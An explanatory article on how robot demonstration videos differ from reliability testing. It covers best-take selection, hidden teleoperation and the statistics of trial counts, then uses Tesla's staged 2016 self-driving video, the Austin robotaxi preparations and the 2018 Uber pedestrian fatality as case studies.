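# Robot demonstrations and reliability testing

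## What a demonstration shows and what a test shows

In a robot demonstration, a company or laboratory shows a machine doing a task, usually in a short video, sometimes on a stage or a public road. Reliability testing means running the machine many times under stated conditions and counting how often it fails. Both produce footage of a robot at work, and viewers often cannot tell which kind of run they are watching, but the two support very different conclusions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed what autonomous robots could do on fourteen industrial, household and navigation tasks in 2026, reported that impressive demonstrations were easy to find but real-world capability was much harder to determine, because a robot that seems to have mastered a task on film may be unreliable in use.

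In a demonstration, whoever wants to show success chooses the setting, the timing or which run the public sees. In a test, the experimenters fix the conditions, the success criterion and the number of trials beforehand, and they count every outcome. A trial is one attempt at the task from a defined start to a defined end, and the success rate is the share of trials that met the criterion. Reliability is the probability that the system does its task without failure under stated conditions for a stated time, distance or number of attempts. Experimenters use the success rate to estimate reliability, but the estimate can be far off when there are few trials.

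(Roboticists also use "demonstration" for the examples from which a robot learns, often recorded while a person steers its arms through the task. They call the learned program, which turns sensor readings into movements, a policy. That use of "demonstration" has nothing to do with showing off.)

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, shows what a test involves. The researchers wanted to know how much a policy gains from training on many tasks at once. They ran 1,800 real-world trials, controlled the starting conditions, and compared policies blind, meaning that the people running a trial did not know which policy was controlling the robot.

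A single success shows that a particular machine can do a task in a particular place, which can be important news. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen household challenges for humanoid robots and expected the hardest to take a year or more. The company Physical Intelligence completed eleven of them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks at least six. That was a reasonable response, since he had doubted that anyone could even demonstrate these tasks so soon. But completing a challenge once doesn't show how reliably a robot can do it. Physical Intelligence described its policies for these tasks as often not consistent, with an average success rate of 52%.

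Likewise, one failure shows that a robot doesn't always work, but little else. In May 2026 a video circulated of a humanoid dancing to "Billie Jean" at a robot shop in Shenzhen. It walked into a step on the stage, recovered, then did so again and collapsed. Futurism's *This Robot Trying to Dance Like Michael Jackson But Wiping Out Pathetically* called the fall a perfect illustration of the trouble with almost all humanoid demonstrations: a pre-programmed routine goes well until something unexpected happens. That may be right, but the clip does not establish it, because people share videos of robots falling when they find them funny, and nobody counted the performances in which this one stayed upright.

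A single feat is also weak evidence that a robot can do related tasks. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (June 2026), Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics said viewers assume that a robot that dances can do whatever a dancing person can do. In Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said robots can perform acrobatics that few humans could but have great difficulty picking up a Coke can. His co-founder Sergey Levine told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any environment is much harder than doing a backflip in one stage demo. He thinks the real measure is large-scale quantitative evaluation in real environments.

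### A delivery robot on a pavement

A wheeled robot that delivers restaurant meals might be designed to work only on the mapped pavements of one district, in daylight and dry weather, at walking pace. Those conditions are its operational design domain. Every real food-delivery deployment that Epoch AI reviewed is also limited to small geographic zones. A reliability figure means little unless the domain is stated with it. If the robot completes 99 out of 100 deliveries on dry summer afternoons, that result doesn't show how reliable it would be in January.

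An edge case is a rare situation that a system's design or testing did not adequately cover, such as a mattress lying across the pavement or a crossing moved by roadworks. Any particular edge case is unlikely, but there are so many kinds that a robot will usually meet none of them in a short run and many in a year of service. According to Epoch AI, wheeled delivery robots are generally reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Distribution shift is a broader change between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it now meets, such as the first snowfall for a robot that has operated only in summer.

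When the robot stops at the mattress, a person in an office may steer it round by remote control, which is called teleoperation. During early trials, an attendant may also walk behind it, ready to intervene. In an automated car, a safety driver, or safety monitor, sits on board to step in when the vehicle errs, and driverless miles are miles driven without such a person in the car. Human help makes it harder to count successes. If the attendant lifts the robot over a kerb, the customer still gets the meal, but the robot did not deliver it alone. Someone making a promotional video can leave this out by starting to film after the kerb, but whoever runs a test has to decide in advance whether such a delivery counts as a success.

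### Five ways a genuine recording can mislead

Genuine footage can mislead viewers about how well a robot works if the makers chose the best take, prepared the setting, kept human help out of view, sped up or cut the footage, or decided what counted as success after seeing the result.

Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker, has given unusually clear evidence of the failures behind its best takes. In August 2021 it released a one-minute video of two Atlas humanoids running an obstacle course and finishing with synchronised backflips. Hackaday's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Dynamic Duo Tackles Obstacle Course* (2021) cautioned that editors of robot videos often keep the successes and cut the many failures. The company showed failures itself in a second, behind-the-scenes video. AI Magazine's *Boston Dynamics bipedal robots complete parkour course* reported that the robots crashed a lot and, in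 repeated runs, got the vault right about half the time. For an earlier gymnastics video, the company had disclosed a success rate of about 80% in the description, according to Digital Trends' *Boston Dynamics shows off Atlas robot doing parkour in new video*. Someone who watched only the two polished clips could not have known that the vault was less reliable than the gymnastics routine. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video might show the one success in 100 attempts.

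Preparing the setting can remove the difficult part of a task before filming starts. Epoch AI describes a robot at Berkeley that helps to assemble a simple IKEA shelf. It handles only one type of plank, the final plank has purpose-built handles, and a human does all the screwing. Often the preparation is harder to see, because the robot has trained in the room where its makers film it. Dipam Patel, a doctoral candidate at Purdue University, advised readers of Ars Technica to ask whether a robot is working in a new environment for the first time or repeating a task in the place where it learned it. The same question applies to the route in Tesla's 2016 self-driving video. Holson says that a skill might not work if the robot is at a different table, under different lighting, with a different sock.

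Human help is harder to see. Hizook's *Being Honest Robot Videos Motion Capture Speedup Rates and Teleoperation*, a blog post of July 2012, discusses a video of the PR1, a research robot from Stanford. Viewers saw the robot coping with unstructured rooms and did not know that a person was teleoperating it throughout. The video was fair evidence that the hardware could make the movements, but no evidence that the robot could choose them. Suspicion of undisclosed teleoperation has since become so common with humanoids that the Chinese company Astribot put the words "no teleoperation" in the corner of a video, as Quartz reported. Help can also come before or between runs. In Epoch AI's review, cooks peel and cut the ingredients for one cooking robot, and many of the demonstrations appear to depend on people putting everything back in place after each attempt.

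The oddest error in the Hizook post came from playback speed. Researchers at UC Berkeley had taught a PR2 robot to fold towels and released a video at 50 times real speed, with the speed given only in the title. The robot needed 20 to 25 minutes for each towel, but CNET reported that it could fold up to 25 towels per minute, overstating its pace at least 500 times. Even in the sped-up video a towel took about half a minute, so CNET seems to have confused minutes per towel with towels per minute. Cuts in a video can also hide a dropped object, a repair or human help, which is why Newman remarks on the suspiciously large number of them in one very impressive demonstration.

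The success criterion is the easiest detail to overlook. Epoch AI's written criterion for a humanoid watering a plant tolerates minor spillage but requires the robot to avoid pouring on leaves or furniture. A clip from the Chinese company MindOn falls short of it because the robot pours somewhat randomly, sometimes on the leaves, and visibly spills water on the floor. A company free to set the criterion after watching the clip could call the same run a success. Scoring rules matter even when nobody hides anything. For the Holson challenges, Physical Intelligence published both an average success rate of 52% and an average task progress of 72%, which gives credit for partial completion. If it had published only the task progress figure, under a vague heading, many readers would have mistaken it for the success rate.

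Video labels help with some of this. Hizook proposed watermarks showing the playback speed, whether the motion is teleoperated, scripted or autonomous, and whether the robot uses a tether or relies on external cameras to locate itself. Ackerman, in *Tips for Making a Good Robot Video*, guidance for members of the engineering body IEEE, also wants the video to make any assistance explicit, and likes to see about 15 seconds of failures at the end. But Hizook's scheme has no label for the number of takes, and a reel of failures does not show how common they were. A viewer can know that a robot was autonomous, untethered and filmed at normal speed without knowing whether it succeeds once in two attempts or once in fifty.

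### The arithmetic of takes and trials

Choosing the best take is so effective because even a mediocre robot will probably succeed at least once in a few attempts. Say a robot succeeds 30% of the time and a crew films ten attempts. The probability that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the crew has about a 97% chance of getting at least one clean take. For a robot with success rate p and N attempts, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a success rate of one half, roughly that of the Atlas vault, five attempts are enough for the same 97%. At Newman's success rate of one in 100, the crew needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of a clean take. If the task takes one minute, that is about five hours of filming.

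The same expression also gives the lowest success rate compatible with a published clip of a successful attempt. If at least one of ten attempts succeeded, that rate is about 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 attempts, it is 0.05%. A viewer who does not know the number of attempts can conclude only that the success rate is above zero.

A test is more informative than a demonstration because the number of trials is known and every failure is counted. Its results can be used to calculate a confidence bound, which is the highest or lowest true success rate compatible with them at a chosen confidence level. A robot with true success rate p completes n trials in a row without a failure with probability p^n. If a robot does this, the experimenter rules out every p for which that probability is below 5%. The lowest remaining p satisfies p^n = 0.05, so the lower bound at 95% confidence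 is 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The 95% means that an experimenter who always calculates bounds this way will set them too high in at most one test out of twenty. It does not mean that this particular robot's true success rate has a 95% chance of being above the bound.

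These numbers are demanding by the standards of the field. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) observe that robotics researchers commonly evaluate policies on fewer than 50 trials. Even a perfect record over 50 trials does not quite establish 95% reliability, and perfect records are rare. With 18 successes in 20 trials, the observed rate is 90%, but the lower bound is only about 72%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the success rate p at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a probability of 5%. When there are no failures in n trials, it equals 0.05^(1/n). Since every real-world trial takes someone's time, Vincent and colleagues use a refinement that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the bound. This brings the bound closer to the true rate on average without lowering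 the confidence level.

The number of trials needed depends on the job. Hacking Academia's *Interpreting Robot Tech Demo Videos*, a podcast episode for researchers, separates applications where imperfect reliability is acceptable from those that require near perfection. Epoch AI thinks a home robot that folded laundry and cleaned with better than 90% reliability would find a large market, but its criterion for warehouse picking is over 99%. A robot would need 29 straight successes to support the first figure and about 300 to support the second.

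The reliability of cars and delivery robots is best measured over distance or time, since a failure can come at any moment. If failures occur at a constant average rate r per kilometre, the probability of none in D kilometres is e^(−rD). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives rD ≈ 3, so after D kilometres without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/D. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also works for hours. A delivery robot that has covered 300 kilometres without a failure may still fail once every 100 kilometres on average. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle has fewer than one serious failure per million kilometres, its makers need about three million kilometres without one. If one failure occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million kilometres, and with two it rises to about 6.3 million.

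### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas hold only if the trials are independent, the conditions represent those in which people will use the robot, and the system stays the same throughout. A demonstration can break all three assumptions, often without anyone intending to deceive. Vincent and colleagues advise researchers to write a test plan before the first trial, stating how many trials they will run and how they will choose the starting conditions.

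Independence means that the outcome of one trial does not affect the outcome of another. Vincent and colleagues say that running trials until enough favourable outcomes have appeared violates their assumptions. If a robot has a true success rate of 70%, a crew that films until the robot succeeds ten times in a row will need about 115 attempts on average. Entering ten out of ten into the formula then gives a lower bound of 74%, which is above the true rate, and a crew that keeps filming long enough will always get this result. Trials can also depend on each other through a shared cause. If a robot makes fifty runs in one afternoon with the same freshly calibrated camera, they may all succeed because of the calibration, and they provide much less information than fifty runs spread over a month.

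When test conditions are unrepresentative, the conclusion can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Vincent and colleagues' paper gives a modest example, in which the sun sets during an experiment and the light changes between trials. A company planning a showcase goes further and picks the conditions that suit the robot best. Success rates can vary widely even within one household chore. Epoch AI cites Physical Intelligence's figures for folding laundry, which are 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. It also describes a 24-hour run in which a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%. If the folds are treated as independent, the lower bound is close to 99%, which is strong evidence about napkins but not about a family's mixed laundry.

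Between takes, engineers adjust a gripper, replace a worn part or retrain the policy on its latest mistake. This is good development practice, but it means that ten takes may be single trials of up to ten different systems, and the early ones are poor evidence about the last. The filmed system may also be specialised. Most of the demonstrations that Epoch AI examined used robots fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings, so a buyer who expects one machine to have all the skills in a company's videos may be expecting a machine that nobody has tested. Commercial products keep changing too. After a software update, the old trials are evidence about the new version only if the maker can argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Such arguments belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

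## Tesla's 2016 self-driving video and later public displays

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through towns south of San Francisco while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands off the wheel. Tesla already sold a driver-assistance system called Autopilot, which helps with steering, braking, speed and lane changes but needs an attentive driver. That year it also began advertising the more ambitious "Full Self-Driving Capability".

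The video runs for nearly four minutes, to the Rolling Stones' "Paint It, Black". *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) describes the car flawlessly negotiating side streets, a highway and a parking lot. Tesla's opening caption read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." The company added that he was doing nothing and the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted on Twitter that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)" through urban streets, onto a highway and back to streets, and then finds a parking spot.

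### What Tesla's Autopilot director testified

In a sworn pretrial deposition in July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained how the company had made the video. The deposition was part of a lawsuit against Tesla by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot engaged. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023, in a story KSL published as *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*.

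According to Elluswamy, the team used 3D mapping on a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's then headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs. One car hit a fence on Tesla's premises during an attempt to show it parking with nobody at the wheel. Reuters also reported, based on the testimony, that the car in the video appeared to stop at red lights and accelerate at green ones, which Tesla's system could not do at the time. Elluswamy said the video did not show how Autopilot performed in a 2016 production car.

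The New York Times had reported some of this in 2021, citing anonymous sources. Elluswamy's account is better evidence because he was under oath, had been a senior engineer on the Autopilot team when Tesla released the video, and still worked there when he testified. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that anyone steered during the published take, so the drive itself may well have been genuine.

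Tesla's filings with the California motor-vehicle regulator give some idea of how hard it was to film a drive without an intervention. Stumpf (2023), in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*, found that Tesla reported 550 miles of automated driving for 2016, 530 of them in October in the days before the video's release. Drivers intervened about once every 2.94 miles. At a constant average rate, a car would have about a 3% chance of completing a ten-mile drive without an intervention (e^(−10/2.94)), but the chance of at least one such drive in 53 attempts, or 530 miles, is about 83%. The ten-mile distance is only an illustration, and the real rate probably changed as engineers fixed problems along the route. Even so, a team with this record could reasonably expect to film a drive without an intervention, even though a customer with the same car could not reasonably expect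 one on any given drive.

Stumpf also relays a Bloomberg report that Musk asked the engineers to make the video even if they had to hard-code some features, which Tesla would bring to production later. Hard-coding a feature means writing a fixed response into the program for a situation the programmers already know about. A hard-coded car might slow down at a junction because an engineer had entered the junction's position, rather than because its cameras had recognised it. Such a drive, like the video of the teleoperated PR1, is weak evidence that the machine can choose its own movements.

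### The caption and Tesla's defence

Elluswamy defended the video in his deposition, saying it was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not to show accurately what customers could get in 2016. This is a respectable purpose, since engineers often film prototypes, which have to do things that the product on sale cannot do yet. According to Bloomberg, Musk likewise told staff that the company would present the video as showing future abilities, not existing ones. Tesla has also long warned customers to keep their hands on the wheel.

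The caption, however, made different claims. It said that the car was driving itself, which may be literally true of the published take if "itself" covers a car with a 3D map of the route and software that no customer had. It also said that the man was not doing anything, which may be true of that take as well.

The claim that the driver was there only for legal reasons is much harder to defend. Drivers had to take over during test runs, so someone needed to be in the seat in case the car made a mistake. A viewer who believed the caption would conclude that the car was reliable enough to drive without him and that only the law prevented it. A single successful take could not have shown this, even if Tesla had done no preparation, and the company's own record of interventions contradicted it.

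Musk's post went further than the caption because it was about "Tesla" rather than one car on one route. The phrase "no human input at all" also left out the people who had mapped the route. Both the caption and the post were in the present tense, but Elluswamy's defence was about what Tesla might build later. Andrew McDevitt, the lawyer who questioned him, told Reuters that it was "obviously misleading" to feature the video without a disclaimer. A sentence saying that this was a prototype on a mapped route would have made the caption consistent with Elluswamy's defence, though it would have made the video somewhat less impressive.

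The defence also depends on whether Tesla could build what it had shown, and the later evidence is mixed. Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software, now called Full Self-Driving (FSD), can handle many driving situations, sometimes for long periods. To that extent, Elluswamy was right about what was possible. But nearly ten years after the video, customers' Teslas still need a person in the driver's seat because the car may need help. In May 2026, Tesla's website warned that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

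### Rehearsals for the Cybercab and Austin

Tesla continued to prepare routes for its public displays, former employees told Reuters in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). Reuters interviewed a former self-driving engineer and nine former data labelers, who marked up video from Tesla's cars so that engineers could train the software on it. Four of the former employees said that, as public events approached, staff worked long hours mapping routes and training the software on specific hazards to make the technology look more capable than it was.

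In October 2024, Musk presented the Cybercab, a two-door robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, to invited guests at the Warner Bros. studio lot near Los Angeles. About 20 prototypes drove slowly around it. "The cars are just going by, with no people," Musk said. Two former labelers said that staff had tested the prototypes every night from 6 p.m. until dawn for weeks beforehand and collected video of the route. Labelers then spent hundreds of hours annotating the curbs and road markings.

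The second event was the robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, which opened in June 2025. That January, Musk had told investors that Tesla had a "generalized AI solution" with no need for "high-precision maps of a locality". Shortly before the launch, Fortune (2025) likewise reported that Tesla's technology, unlike its rivals', did not require detailed maps. But two employees with direct knowledge of the work told Reuters that Tesla had spent months filming stop lights, road signs and other features of the small zone where the cars would run. Labelers annotated the footage so the software could handle difficult situations, such as picking up passengers and responding to emergency vehicles. Three employees said the labeling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on making the Austin pilot go smoothly.

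Human help continued after the launch. A monitor in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely could take control of the car. Labelers in Utah could see from the videos when a remote monitor had taken over. Passengers therefore could not be sure that the software had driven the whole trip, even if the monitor in the car had done nothing.

These accounts come from unnamed former employees, and Reuters' reporters did not see the internal videos the labelers described. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. But several people independently described the same kind of work, and the service's slow growth fits their accounts. In July 2025 Musk predicted that robotaxis would serve half the American population by the end of the year. Almost a year after the launch, Tesla had only about 50 robotaxis in Austin, according to a presentation by city officials. Caution or a shortage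 of suitable cars could also explain the slow growth, so the small fleet does not prove that the software depended on local preparation.

Preparation can be legitimate. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, maps each city extensively before launching there, which probably makes passengers safer. Unlike Waymo, Musk claimed to do without local maps, and he called Waymo's "very localized solutions" "quite fragile". His claim that current owners would get full autonomy through a software update depends on the cars working on unprepared roads.

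### Why a prepared route is weak evidence about other roads

When a company prepares a car for a demonstration route, a clean run there doesn't show whether the car can handle unfamiliar roads. Suppose one car can read a road it has never seen, while another relies on a map and on training for one particular route. If both complete that route nine times out of ten, a clean run is equally likely with either car, so it doesn't help an observer tell them apart. If the first car also succeeds nine times out of ten on an unfamiliar road, but the second succeeds only two times out of ten, a clean run on that road is 4.5 times as likely with the first car and is therefore evidence of general ability.

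If the car completed the same route 59 times in a row, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 95%, but only on that route, which the company chose. To reach the same bound for trips across the city, the tester could pick 59 at random without telling the engineers which ones, and the car would have to complete each on the first attempt.

A former employee described the Austin cars similarly, telling Reuters that the company had trained a car to operate in a restricted zone and "You can't get creative outside of that." Training on particular streets can be a more serious problem for an observer than mapping them. Testers can remove a map to see how the car drives without it, but they can't easily separate what a program learned from one street from what it learned about streets in general.

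If a company prepares every road on which its cars will operate, preparation is part of the product, and trips chosen at random from the prepared zone test it fairly. The company can then claim reliability only within that zone, and it still has to show how quickly and cheaply it can prepare the next one. The former Tesla employees thought the labor-intensive safeguards they had worked on could not be deployed widely. They may have been too pessimistic, since Waymo now runs driverless cars in 11 American metropolitan areas after mapping them. But a business that has to prepare each city is very different from one that can enable autonomy everywhere with a software update.

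Two former employees said the software was still erratic while Tesla prepared for Austin, and that each new version improved some driving behaviors and worsened others. Screens in the Utah office displayed the miles between driver interventions, a figure that one of the employees said went "up and down like the stock market". If they are right, a good run in Austin was weak evidence of how the software would drive a few versions later, even on the same streets.

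### The California marketing case and the lawsuits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, challenged how Tesla described its cars. The Los Angeles Times reported the accusation in August 2022 in *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022). The DMV dates its filing against Tesla's two licenses to November 2023. The case concerned marketing since May 2021, mainly on Tesla's website, and not the 2016 video. But Tesla had used wording very similar to the video's, advertising a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

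Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, and had implicitly approved both by not acting. It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reported. A regulator's years of inaction have no bearing on whether the cars could do what the advertisements described, though they might be a reason for leniency.

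An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla that November, proposing to suspend its manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. In December, the California DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had by then changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

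The California DMV announced on 17 February 2026, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. Since 23 January, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026), new Teslas in the United States and Canada have come with only adaptive cruise control as standard, and customers who want the car to steer must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

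Tesla complied but did not accept the finding. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that within days of the announcement, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, saying it "wrongfully and baselessly" labels the company a false advertiser. According to electrive, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were actually confused. That is a serious point about harm, but an advertisement can be false even if no buyer believes it.

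What buyers saw and believed also matters in a California lawsuit over Tesla's claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2025 a federal judge allowed thousands of buyers to sue as a group, but on 16 October 2026 an appeals court threw out that order because the plaintiffs could not show that every member had been exposed to the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The judges did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case is still pending.

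A jury in Florida returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla in 2025 over a crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a young woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness, and in November 2026 it was still urging the appeals court to vacate the verdict. It had agreed in August to settle another suit, over a fatal crash in 2023, in which the plaintiffs blamed both the technology and its marketing (Kang, 2026, *Tesla, Calif. Family Settle Suit Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

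In a newer lawsuit, a fired Tesla manager accuses the company of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis, according to *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026). The allegation is unproven. If it is true, some of the rides that passengers saw as evidence of the software's ability depended on overextended human supervisors.

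## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

Uber also relied on people to catch its software's mistakes when it tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of those cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own sensors and software. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and the software had been in control for about 19 minutes.

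The fullest account of the Uber crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Cars from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had driven the same 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, and the safety driver in the crash had completed it 73 times. Over the previous 18 months, ATG had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, which made other drivers appear to be the main danger. But safety drivers could take over whenever the software erred, so the laps did not show what it would have done alone.

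### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
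| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
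| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. Herzberg's classification changed so often that the software kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. It alternately predicted that she was standing still and that she was travelling along the next lane, and neither prediction put her in the car's path.

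The Uber car slowed by about 1 mph before the software recognised any danger, but only because it was approaching a right turn. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it no longer had room to steer round the pedestrian, and it hit her at 39 mph.

### How ATG had designed the car to respond

ATG's software did not account for pedestrians intending to cross the road away from a crossing. It could extrapolate their movement, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. Jaywalking was a familiar hazard. ATG used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers for it, and the drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers on the road. The NTSB concluded that ATG had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk.

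ATG had also restricted sudden braking. If the car could avoid a collision only by decelerating at more than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or by changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real, or the safety driver could take over, though the driver received no alert. ATG was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

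The earlier confusion probably contributed more to Herzberg's death than the one-second delay. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres from her. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, so even if the car had braked at that rate immediately, it would have reached her at about 18 mph. ATG also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit of 5 m/s³ the car would still have been doing about 35 mph. These rough figures ignore any lag in the brakes, but they suggest that removing the delay alone would have achieved little. After the crash, ATG removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³.

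Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but ATG disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Uber said this was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary report as quoted by Fortune (2018). Volvo and ATG later told investigators that the braking was disabled because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. In 17, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and came from the manufacturer, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

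With both kinds of emergency braking restricted or disabled, ATG depended on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

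The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were ATG's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. ATG had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. According to research the NTSB cites, people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. A safety driver is therefore least likely to catch the rare errors that remain after a lot of testing, and more uneventful laps may make the problem worse.

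### The ride planned for Uber's chief executive

*Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* (Matousek) cites a New York Times report, published shortly after the crash, that ATG employees had also been anxious to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a test ride planned for April. Khosrowshahi cancelled an April trip to check on the programme in Phoenix, but Uber told Fortune (2018) that the cancellation was unrelated to the crash.

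In November 2018, Business Insider published a more detailed account based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. They said ATG's leaders feared that Khosrowshahi might close the unit and wanted to show him progress on what staff called "Dara's ride". The leaders were also planning a big public demonstration for the end of the year. In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in the public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Within weeks they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

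The timing is suggestive but does not establish that the planned ride caused the crash. The reason the engineers gave in their email was that sudden manoeuvres could endanger inattentive drivers nearby. An employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Some employees thought their leaders wanted to make the car seem further along than it was, while others blamed poor communication between teams. Business Insider wrote only that the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss". *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, a follow-up by Matousek and Bort, dropped the "may" without clear new evidence. Neither the NTSB's probable cause nor its list of findings mentions the ride. Even if the ride did influence the braking rules, that would not explain why the software failed to predict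 Herzberg's path in the preceding four seconds.

The documents do support the narrower claim that managers were asking for a smoother ride while the software was still immature. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a blog post, explains why this is risky. A car can't brake for every uncertain object, so engineers have to decide how probable a danger must be before the car responds. They can make the ride smoother by having the car brake for fewer possible dangers.

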